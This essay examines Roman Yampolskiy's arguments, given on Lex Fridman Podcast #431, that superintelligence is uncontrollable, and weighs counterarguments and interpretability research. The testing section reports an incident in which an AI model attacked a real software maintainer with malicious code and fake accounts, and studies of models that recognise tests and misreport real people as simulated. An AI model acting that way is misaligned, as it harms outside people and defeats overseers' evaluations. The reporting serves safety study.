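# Roman Yampolskiy's case for near-certain AI doom on Lex Fridman Podcast #431

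## The interview, the 99.9 percent figure and the three bad futures

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has studied for more than a decade whether people can keep advanced artificial intelligence under control. He came to the subject from security, after doctoral work on keeping bots out of online casinos. Many credit him with coining the term "AI safety" in a 2011 paper. At first he expected to help solve the problem, but after almost ten years he concluded that nobody can. He set out his reasons in a 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. On 2 June 2024 he discussed them for over two hours with Lex Fridman, a computer scientist and podcaster, in episode 431 of Fridman's show. News sites led their reports on the conversation with a single number, a 99.9 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity.

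Yampolskiy favours narrow AI, meaning a system built for one kind of problem, and his usual example is software that predicts protein structures. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as he defined it in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, is a system that can perform in any domain where a human can, so it could do any job an employer might hire a person for. A superintelligence, the kind of system his warning concerns, is better than all humans in all domains. He complained that people had begun to say AGI when they meant superintelligence. The interview also mixes the two terms, since Fridman's introduction is about AGI and his first question is about "super intelligent AI". Yampolskiy thought in 2024 that existing models already beat the average person when averaged over common tasks.

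P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term dates back at least to a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong, and it reached newspapers in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. People don't agree on which outcome, period or conditions it covers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to calculate it, and quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has given his own estimates, as saying that anyone who gives one "is really just making a wild guess".

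### Where the 99.9 percent comes from

Fridman was the first in the episode to put a number on Yampolskiy's view. In his introduction, he said that the engineers he talks to put P(doom) at around 1 to 20 percent, that others say 70, 80 or 90, and that Yampolskiy's figure was "99.99 and many more nines percent". He then asked Yampolskiy directly for the probability. Yampolskiy asked over what timeframe, and Fridman proposed a hundred years. Yampolskiy answered without giving a probability. He compared safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and asked what the chances were of writing the most complex program ever with no bugs and keeping it that way for a century.

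He did say "99.9" in the interview, but more than an hour later and about formal verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a program does what its designers intended. He said that with enough resources, engineers might get to 99.9 percent and then closer still, but never to 100. The figure describes how safe a system could be made, not how likely it is to kill everyone. When Fridman asked about the chance that we live in a computer simulation, Yampolskiy put it near 100 percent, the only probability he placed that high.

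A few days after the episode's release, Altchek reported in Business Insider's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out* that Yampolskiy had told Fridman he "pegs it as 99.9% within the next hundred years". The transcript contains no such statement. Fridman suggested the hundred years, and his own wording would have implied at least 99.99 percent. Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* gave the same 99.9 percent figure, also citing the episode.

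Other figures have also been published. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* had already put his estimate at 99.999999 percent that April. The article quotes him calling Elon Musk's 10 to 20 percent "a bit too conservative", but it doesn't quote him on the higher figure. In September 2024 the episode notes for Doom Debates' *Debate with Roman Yampolskiy* (2024) listed his estimate as 99.999 percent and that of the host, Liron Shapira, as 50. Two years later Axios reported 99.99. Read literally, these are very different forecasts. Humanity has one chance in a thousand at 99.9 percent and one in a hundred million at 99.999999, so anyone who had calculated the first figure would care about the difference.

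Yampolskiy has shown little concern about any of them, and has since explained why. When the podcaster Joe Rogan put "99.9" to him in July 2025, he answered, according to Speak's machine-made transcript *#2345*, that this was "another way of saying we can't control superintelligence indefinitely". Moments earlier he had described the estimates of AI company leaders as insanely high, though "not like mine". He gave his fullest explanation in September 2026 on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification (2026), when Hagens asked whether he had changed his 99 percent. The number "just represents the impossibility" of a controlled superintelligence, he said, and none of its nines corresponds to any property of a model. Similarly, someone asked for the odds of building a perpetual motion machine will say zero without having measured anything.

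So the near-certainty is his and the digits are not. His gloss also changes what the number is about. A P(doom) for the coming century, leaving aside disasters caused by people who do control their AI, is a product of three things:

P(doom) = P(someone builds a superintelligence) × P(nobody can control it, if built) × P(doom, if nobody controls it)

Yampolskiy's impossibility claim is about the middle term. Even if he is entirely right and that term equals one, someone who gave even odds to each of the other two would arrive at 25 percent. He has sounded pessimistic about the first term, but he allows for exceptions. When Fridman asked what could prove him wrong, he began with a catastrophe that stops the development of advanced microchips. On the third term, he told Hagens that once a superintelligence exists it is "a question of time before it decides to do something with us", which leaves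 open what it would do.

### What others estimate

Almost everyone else who has offered a number is lower, and most are far lower.

| Who | Estimate | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in a survey | median 5%, mean 14.4% | 2023 | extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | below 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wiping out humanity |
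| Engineers, according to Fridman | 1–20% | June 2024 | AGI killing all humans |
| Lex Fridman himself | about 10% | June 2025 | "doom", unspecified |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | September 2026 | extinction within a decade |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | above 95% | undated | "doom", unspecified |

The survey is the best guide to opinion in the field because about 2,700 researchers took part. The other rows each show one person's view or, for the engineers, Fridman's impression of those he talks to. The survey's mean is almost three times its median because a minority gave very high answers. Yampolskiy told Rogan that surveys of machine learning experts were giving 30 percent, but both the mean and the median in this survey are lower.

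Hubinger's figure is the most striking of the low ones because he leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable models. He gave it while publicly backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. His estimate covers a decade and the survey's covered a century, so the two numbers differ more than they appear to.

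LeCun's view has not changed much. By September 2026, Axios reported, he was calling any figure a wild guess and the danger "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". At the other end, Yudkowsky, whose book on the subject is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the chance that things go well at up to 5 percent. That is as much as fifty times the 0.1 percent implied by the figure the press gave for Yampolskiy.

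### Death, torture and the loss of work

When Fridman asked whether extinction was the main worry, Yampolskiy distinguished three kinds of risk. X-risk, or existential risk, is that everyone dies. S-risk, or suffering risk, is that everyone wishes they were dead. I-risk, or ikigai risk, is that people live on but lose what gave their lives meaning.

Yampolskiy declined to say how the first future, in which everyone dies, would happen. He mentioned nanotechnology, synthetic biology and nuclear weapons, but dismissed the list because it answered only the question of how *he* would kill everyone. Squirrels plotting against humans, he said, would never think of the methods humans could come up with. In an April 2026 interview for the British show Triggernometry, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he reversed the comparison, saying that squirrels have no concept of the guns and traps people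 could use on them. He also said there that a superintelligence might kill people as a side effect of freezing the planet, which it might do because computers run more efficiently in the cold. He conceded at once that such examples were "not grounded in anything".

Fridman did not accept that the possibilities were endless. He said people can reason about the outcomes any method must lead to, such as a failed power supply or an artificial pathogen, and prepare for those. His reply is fair. Although the squirrel analogy shows that failing to imagine an attack is poor evidence of safety, it doesn't show that the gap between a future machine and people will be as wide as the one between people and squirrels.

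To illustrate s-risk in the 2024 interview, Yampolskiy imagined a psychopath or a doomsday cult that wants to torture everyone for as long as possible and has an AI that understands human biology well enough to do it. Torture normally ends when the victim dies, but if the same system has cured ageing, "that limit can be removed as well". Fridman doubted that anyone in history had set out to maximise suffering, since the worst tyrants seem to have thought they were doing good. Yampolskiy pointed to people with no empathy and to school shooters, who he thought would have killed millions with better weapons, but Fridman replied that we don't know that.

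Neither man raised a difficulty with this scenario. A torturer who gets what he wants from a superintelligence controls it, at least for a while, and Yampolskiy's thesis is that nobody can control one indefinitely. His later versions avoid the problem by leaving out the human torturer. On The Great Simplification he spoke of a "digital hell" that might come from a machine's "scientific curiosity about pain". He also explained why he brings the subject up. When Hagens asked how to discuss the worst cases without causing fear and paralysis, he replied that he hopes for fear and paralysis among the developers of superintelligence.

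David Althaus and Lukas Gloor had already used the term in a 2016 essay, *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, for outcomes with suffering far beyond anything in Earth's history. They considered animals and digital minds as well as people, whereas Yampolskiy's examples are nearly all about humans.

I-risk is Yampolskiy's own idea, from his work with Soenke Ziesche. The two wrote a 2020 paper on ikigai and the ethics of AI and later co-wrote *Considerations on the AI Endgame* (2025). Ikigai is a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. In Yampolskiy's version, a person finds it in an occupation they enjoy and are good at, and that society needs and will pay for. A machine that does everything better would remove most of those conditions at once. Artists and scientists would find that nobody wants their work. At a lower level, he describes complete unemployment: "We're not losing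 10% of jobs. We're losing all jobs." In his account, this would happen within one generation, too fast for anyone to work out another way to live.

Fridman objected that machines have beaten the best human chess players for decades, yet people still play each other, hold tournaments and enjoy the game. He asked why people couldn't leave productivity to the machines and approach everything else as they do chess. Yampolskiy called this "an option" and did not argue.

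The objection is partly right, since people can still enjoy a skill that machines do better, and still pay to watch others use it. But ikigai in his sense also requires that someone needs the work, and a world where people have only hobbies does not meet that requirement.

His own view of this future has softened. He told Triggernometry that many jobs are so bad that people should be glad to lose them, and that taxing AI and robots would replace the income. He said meaning would be harder to replace, because if everyone were told to go fishing, there would be eight billion people at the lake. On The Great Simplification in September 2026, he compared the jobless to pensioners, who socialise and go fishing, and said he didn't think people would be bored.

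Fridman proposed a fourth future in the same exchange. He suspected that most bad outcomes do not involve death. People might live like squirrels in a zoo, fed and entertained, without knowing where they are. Yampolskiy developed the idea, saying humans could be safe and alive but decide nothing, "like animals in a zoo". When the hosts of Triggernometry suggested the life of a well-loved pet, he called it "one of the better outcomes" and reminded them that owners sometimes neuter their pets or have them put to sleep.

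### A universe for each person

Yampolskiy replied to the chess objection with a proposal from one of his earlier papers, on what he calls personal universes. The proposal starts from the fact that people want different things, which is a problem for value alignment, the task of getting an AI to want what people want. Religions and cultures disagree about ethics, individuals disagree about politics and room temperature, and some disputes allow no compromise, such as when two faiths claim the same holy site.

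Yampolskiy would give every person a simulated universe, realistic enough to pass for the real one, in which that person decides what happens. You could be a king or a slave there, and you could invite others to visit. A superintelligence would run the simulations and look after everyone's physical needs. It would only have to satisfy each person separately, instead of finding one set of values for eight billion people. Fridman summed this up as converting a multi-agent problem into a single-agent one, and Yampolskiy agreed that this was the aim.

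Personal universes do remove much of the disagreement over values, but they don't solve the control problem. The system must still understand what one person wants, which Yampolskiy grants is unsolved though "much easier", and everybody's life now depends on whatever runs the simulations. If people can't control that system, they are like animals in a zoo, however pleasant their universes are. The proposal also leaves open who else lives in these worlds. Yampolskiy said he would not want a game in which children are literally tortured, so somebody has to set limits on what a person may do in a private universe, which brings back the disagreement about shared values. Fridman objected for a different reason. He thought people come to understand themselves partly through conflict with others, which the design removes.

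### What counts as doom

It is unclear which of these futures a P(doom) of 99.9 percent refers to. In his introduction, Fridman defines it within a few sentences as both the destruction of human civilization and the killing of all humans. He used the first definition in his question to Yampolskiy, while Altchek's report was about extinction. Yampolskiy's explanation in 2026 was about losing control, which is compatible with every future on his list.

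The confusion extends beyond Yampolskiy. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who defined existential risk in 2002, included the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Keeping humans in a comfortable zoo could therefore be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but it isn't what Yampolskiy calls x-risk. One question in the 2023 survey also covered both extinction and permanent disempowerment. The choice of definition can change an estimate considerably. In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50 percent, but the chance that most or all humans die at only about 20 percent. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalled once thinking that catastrophe was likely but outright doom extremely unlikely, because humans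 are so varied, widespread and resourceful.

Yampolskiy's case depends heavily on what "doom" means. If it covers any future in which people no longer make the decisions, then showing that nobody can control a superintelligence comes close to showing that building one means doom. If it means extinction, he must also show that an uncontrollable machine will kill everyone, when it could instead keep them as pets.

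## Why he says a superintelligence cannot be predicted, explained or verified

Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can control a superintelligence starts from the limits of what people can know about one. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that before anyone built such a system, he would want tools to explain everything about its design and workings, predict its intermediate steps as well as its final goal, and verify that it does what people intended. He argues in his book that these tools will always fall short for a system smarter than its users. If he is right, developers could never be certain in advance that a superintelligence was safe, although that alone would not make it dangerous.

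### Predicting a smarter agent

Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even when they know the objectives. He published a proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) and repeated it in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). It works by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
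2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The argument rules out a person foreseeing every decision a superintelligence makes, but a person could still foresee many of them, just as a weak chess player often knows that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. Yampolskiy grants this in *On Controllability of AI*, which says that people can still predict better than chance and that prediction is hardest in novel domains.

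The proof also assumes that the predictor works unaided. Somebody with a copy of the program could run it on the same inputs and see the decision, which takes no cleverness. Yampolskiy would probably object, since he told Fridman that he compares machines with a human who has paper and a pencil, and that adding an AI to the human's side "seems like cheating". But safety engineers are free to use that kind of help. The bigger problem is that nobody can give the copy, ahead of time, everything the original will encounter in the world.

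An amateur playing a modern chess engine can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the engine. But the amateur can be nearly certain that the engine will win, knowing only that its goal is checkmate and that it plays much better.

Similarly, people who knew a superintelligence's goals could be fairly confident of the outcome without predicting any of its actions, whether those goals included human flourishing or were incompatible with human survival. Unpredictable actions alone are therefore not evidence of doom. It matters more whether anyone can know the goals. Yampolskiy's definition assumes that they are known, but he is less willing to assume this in practice. He told Fridman that developers no longer design AI in detail but grow it like a plant, feeding it data and computing power, and then spend years finding out what it can do.

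The comparison with chess fails in a way that supports Yampolskiy's argument. In chess only the result counts and no move hurts a bystander, but in the real world two plans can reach the same goal while only one of them kills people along the way. Someone who knows that a system's goal is to cure cancer still doesn't know what it will do to get there, which is a good reason to want to predict the intermediate steps as well.

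Fridman argued that AI progresses gradually, with each model only somewhat more capable than the last, so engineers who had worked with GPT-4 would know roughly what to defend against in GPT-5. Yampolskiy said he would agree if developers could list exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it, but they can't. A defence doesn't require such a complete list, since towns build flood walls without forecasting each wave. His better reply was that a system may go on learning after release, as a child does, so what engineers observe in testing may stop being true. He also concludes that if nobody can say what a superintelligence would do, nobody can give informed consent to the experiment of building one.

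### Explaining what a network does

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy argues that advanced AIs will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will fail to understand some of the explanations that are accurate. His main reason is that a complete account of a decision would have to cover all of a network's connections, possibly trillions of them, and would then simply be the model again. Any explanation short enough to understand leaves something out. He compared it to a list of the top ten reasons you got fired, which is informative but incomplete. He added that a clever system could use what is left out to deceive people, by wording an explanation so that different listeners take it differently.

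He also sees a danger that progress in explaining AI could make it more capable, because a system could improve itself more easily if someone translated its network into readable code.

His dilemma depends on requiring explanations to be complete. A mechanic who says that a car won't start because the battery is flat leaves out nearly everything about the car, but may still be right. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. Yampolskiy also wants a single human to absorb the whole explanation. Teams of engineers understand airliners part by part, though nobody absorbs the whole explanation of an airliner.

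Researchers can test whether a neural network can be broken down into parts that people understand, and the evidence changed in 2026. Many researchers had thought that individual neurons, the small units inside a network, responded to unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in an image-recognition network that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a project that Nick Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons.

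Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He thinks what looked like arbitrary mixing was mostly neurons expanding from one concept to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself".

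Other teams reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons can describe a model's computation as compactly as the features that researchers train separate networks to extract. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron that fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel adds the word "John" in both cases, which explains the seemingly arbitrary pairing. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Single facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

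These findings suggest that Yampolskiy is too pessimistic about understanding the parts of current models, but they are weaker evidence about whole models. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and his 90 percent depends on what counts as one job. Qwen3-32B has more than a million neurons, and knowing what each one detects isn't enough to explain how thousands of them together produce a decision.

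Size is also still a problem. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, backed Cammarata's essay with measurements. In one test, they kept only the most active 8 percent or so of the neurons in selected components of one model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token, roughly a word, fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Anyone trying to follow a decision has to follow all of them, so the increase supports Yampolskiy.

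*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) cites a harsher critic, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent probably measure different things, since labeling a neuron falls far short of explaining the computation it takes part in. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that no one outside the leading labs knows whether the methods work on the labs' unpublished designs.

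Safety may not require a full explanation. An auditor mainly wants to know whether a network contains something specific, such as a disposition to deceive. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons help auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, although they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Showing that a network has no hidden behaviours is harder. An auditor who understands 97 percent of the neurons can't say what the rest do, so Yampolskiy's demand for completeness is reasonable here.

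### Who verifies the verifier

A verifier is anything that checks whether a proof or a system is correct. Yampolskiy's 2016 paper *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* covers people, communities, programs, oracles and superintelligences as verifiers. He trusts none of them completely. He told Fridman that peer review means two people approved an article. Mathematicians have found errors in theorems they had accepted for centuries, and some new proofs are so long that they can't agree on whether they work. AI could help, but AI is software that also needs verifying, as does the program that verifies it, which leads to what he calls an "infinite regress of verifiers". Having a system verify itself doesn't solve the problem, because its approval is circular.

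Yampolskiy also argues that engineers can prove a small program with fixed code matches its design, but a system that rewrites itself may lose the property they proved. When Fridman asked whether such a system could be verified, Yampolskiy said no, because it could always cheat by keeping parts of its code somewhere outside. He also doubts that anyone can prove things about the physical world, including people's states of mind, and said he couldn't tell whether Fridman was happy or sad.

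The objection about self-modification is weaker than it sounds, because developers could require a new proof before any change takes effect. The difficulty would then be stopping the system from bypassing the checker. Still, a mild version of what he worries about already happens. AI agents on long tasks write summaries of their earlier work and continue from those, so their behaviour can change while the network stays the same.

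*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes the most ambitious plan for verification. The plan combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification within that model. Its scale for specifications runs from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which covers everything humans might want in every context.

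Fridman asked Yampolskiy where the paper falls short. Yampolskiy called it wonderful research and said he had proposed formal proofs of AI safety himself before concluding that they would never give complete certainty. He said the hardware, the channel to the user and the model of the world would all need checking. He also described a catch-22 in which verifying a new system requires another system already proven safe.

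Like the paper, Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on developers rather than the public. But the paper calls for evidence that justifies high confidence, while he wants 100 percent indefinitely, because he expects even rare errors to add up to a disaster over a century.

### What machine-checked mathematics changes

For proofs, at least, the catch-22 has an answer. A verifier can be much simpler than whatever produced the proof, because checking a proof is easier than finding it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing mathematics precisely. A proof in Lean is code, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed rules. The check is the same whether the steps came from a famous mathematician or from an AI that nobody understands. People can read the kernel and write independent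 versions of it, so the regress stops at a short program, the computer it runs on and the people who read the theorem.

AI companies now use Lean on a scale that no human referee could handle. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and needed a machine with 96 processor cores. The post also mentions a past soundness bug in Lean, a flaw that could let a false proof through. Yampolskiy is therefore right that no verifier is perfect, but people can find and repair a flaw in a small program.

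Lean can't check whether a theorem means what its readers think it means. Xena gives a short statement in Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But the natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false. An expert would spot this at once, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

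The same gap is far wider for AI safety. Mathematicians know what Fermat's Last Theorem is and can correct a misstatement of it, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm. Such a definition would have to specify what counts as a person, an injury or consent, and how a machine would recognise each through its sensors. Even then, the proof would hold only as far as the model of the world was accurate. An AI that writes flawless proofs doesn't solve this, because the difficulty is deciding what to prove.

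Narrower guarantees are more realistic. Engineers can state exactly what it means for a program never to open a network connection, and a proof that a dangerous system never does so would restrict it without anyone having to define harm.

### Tests that a system may recognise

Where developers can't prove a system is safe, they test it. Yampolskiy told Fridman that a test can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out. Testers know what the right answers from a narrow system look like, but a general system can meet any situation. They may also never think to ask about one of its abilities, just as you could talk to a savant without learning that he multiplies 20-digit numbers in his head. A system may also detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason, then change later, in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn.

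Testing can't rule out every failure, but it can put an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If a product has no failures in 300 independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. This assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use. Unlike a drug, an AI might be able to detect that it is being tested, in which case 300 trials without a failure would show only how it behaves in tests.

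A 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, is a documented example of this problem. AISI had asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The agents had internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* says an agent acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Anthropic counts nine such runs among the 43 by its model Claude Mythos 5.

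In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. The testers had set the goal, but they discovered what the model had done only after their security team noticed unusual data transfers.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulation. They edited the summary from which the model resumed its work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more evidence they added, the more often Mythos 5's answers to their questions stated that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it resumed the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 pieces added, so a test that relied on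 questions would have missed the problem. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

The model's explanations were also unreliable. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, for instance because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human developers use those files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training to complete tasks encourages it, though they say their evidence for this cause is indirect. Yampolskiy predicts inaccurate explanations like this one, but motivated reasoning is not necessarily a deliberate lie.

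Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 percent of samples. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent, and Opus 5.5, another newer Anthropic model, never did. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of samples. The researchers can't say whether the newer models behave better or just recognise tests more often. The findings support Yampolskiy's warning about clean results, though they don't show that these models would attack in real use.

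Bad results can be ambiguous as well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the attack in 32 percent of samples, but in 89 percent it wrote in its reasoning that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet. The researchers advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously anyway, partly because Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated. They found these suspicions in the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that influences a model. If auditors could find the neurons that respond to signs of a test, they could switch those neurons off and rerun the test, but they would have to be sure they had found them all.

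## The argument that control is impossible

Riders control horses without understanding a horse's brain, so limits on what people can know about a system don't prove that they can't control it. Yampolskiy therefore needs a separate argument that control is impossible. He set it out in *On Controllability of AI* and later used it in his book's chapter on uncontrollability. A journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in 2022.

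Yampolskiy collected dozens of definitions of the control problem and reduced them to the question of how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". A solution has to provide safety, control and the benefits at the same time. He mainly argues that safety and control conflict.

Yampolskiy considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could control anything easier. But people who fail in the hardest case could still succeed in easier ones, and he grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable.

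He also complains that researchers started work on the problem without first showing that it can be solved. But he quotes a warning from Yudkowsky, who is nearly as pessimistic, that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of. A single working design would refute that claim.

### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control. His example is a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

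- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

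The machine uses more of its own judgment at each step. He then argues that none of the four can provide both safety and control "with 100% certainty":

1. Give an explicitly controlled AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. So no AI can follow every order.
2. Under delegated control the AI makes the decisions, so people have no control, and they are unsafe whenever its values differ from theirs.
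3. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes. They trade safety against control and guarantee neither.

The first step is valid but shows no danger. Yampolskiy modelled the order "Disobey!" on the sentence "This sentence is false", and the order has no correct response for the same reason that the sentence has no truth value. A self-driving car that receives it can stay parked and ask what the passenger means. The car has failed to obey, but nobody is hurt, and it may still stop whenever someone tells it to. An office clerk can't obey the order either, but that doesn't make the clerk uncontrollable.

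Yampolskiy has accepted much of this. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) write that the proof covers only explicit control and works only in "degenerate conditions". They add that it applies equally to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even to a person's control over himself. They call for more research on the other three kinds of control.

His main example of delegated control is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy replies that an AI following the wishes of a humanity ten million steps more advanced would serve strangers. The AI might have to replace or rewire the people alive today, and those strangers might even decide that nobody should have children.

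That is a reasonable worry about one proposal. To extend it to all delegated control, he argues that an adviser who shared our values would not be very useful. But people hire accountants because they know tax law, and don't need them to have better values. A machine with our values and far more knowledge would be useful too. The hard question is whether anyone can build one, and this argument isn't about that. He also describes a case in which delegated control mostly works. Babies are much safer with parents than without them, although the parents are more intelligent and make the decisions.

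The third step matters most, because a car that pulls onto the shoulder is closer to what people want. Yampolskiy says very little about the two middle kinds. When von Wendt and Ellen summarised the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter complained that it dealt with two extreme cases and offered no support for the claim that nothing between them could work. Linda Linsefors, whose feedback also appears there, thought the summary had picked some of the paper's weakest parts and understated the value of its survey of impossibility results from other fields.

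### What 100 percent leaves out

Even if all three steps were sound, they would show only that nobody can guarantee perfect safety together with perfect control. No airliner or drug meets that standard. Yampolskiy replies that where humanity's existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that in ordinary cybersecurity, someone whose account is hacked gets a new password and moves on, but that there would be no second chance with a superintelligence.

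An irreversible failure does justify a much stricter standard. But a system with a one in a billion chance of failing and a system with a 50 percent chance both fall short of 100 percent certainty, so the proof doesn't distinguish between them, even though the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to build one.

Yampolskiy writes that as a system becomes more capable, its autonomy rises and people's control over it falls, so developers could give up some capability to keep some control. The result could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". In Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short version of the argument, he calls this balance "our best chance to protect our species". Yet *On Controllability of AI* also concludes that no safe design for a superintelligence exists. The two statements are consistent only if the limited system is less than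 a superintelligence.

### Rice's theorem

For its second argument, the paper collects impossibility results from other fields. The most relevant is Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, as is the case with harming people.

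To see why, suppose that someone has written a perfect checker, which reads any program and correctly answers whether it will ever launch a missile. Give it a program with two instructions:

1. Go through the even numbers from 4 upwards until you find one that is not the sum of two primes.
2. Launch the missile.

The program launches the missile only if the search ends. To answer, the checker must settle Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists and which mathematicians have failed to prove or disprove for more than 250 years. If someone replaced the first instruction with a different program, the checker's answer would reveal whether that program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine this for all programs, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

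Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the same construction to prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program will harm humans. They assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, and concluded that nobody can compute a complete solution to containing one. They acknowledged that engineers handle other undecidable problems with approximate methods. The best case for containment, they wrote, is an error rate "arbitrarily small, yet positive".

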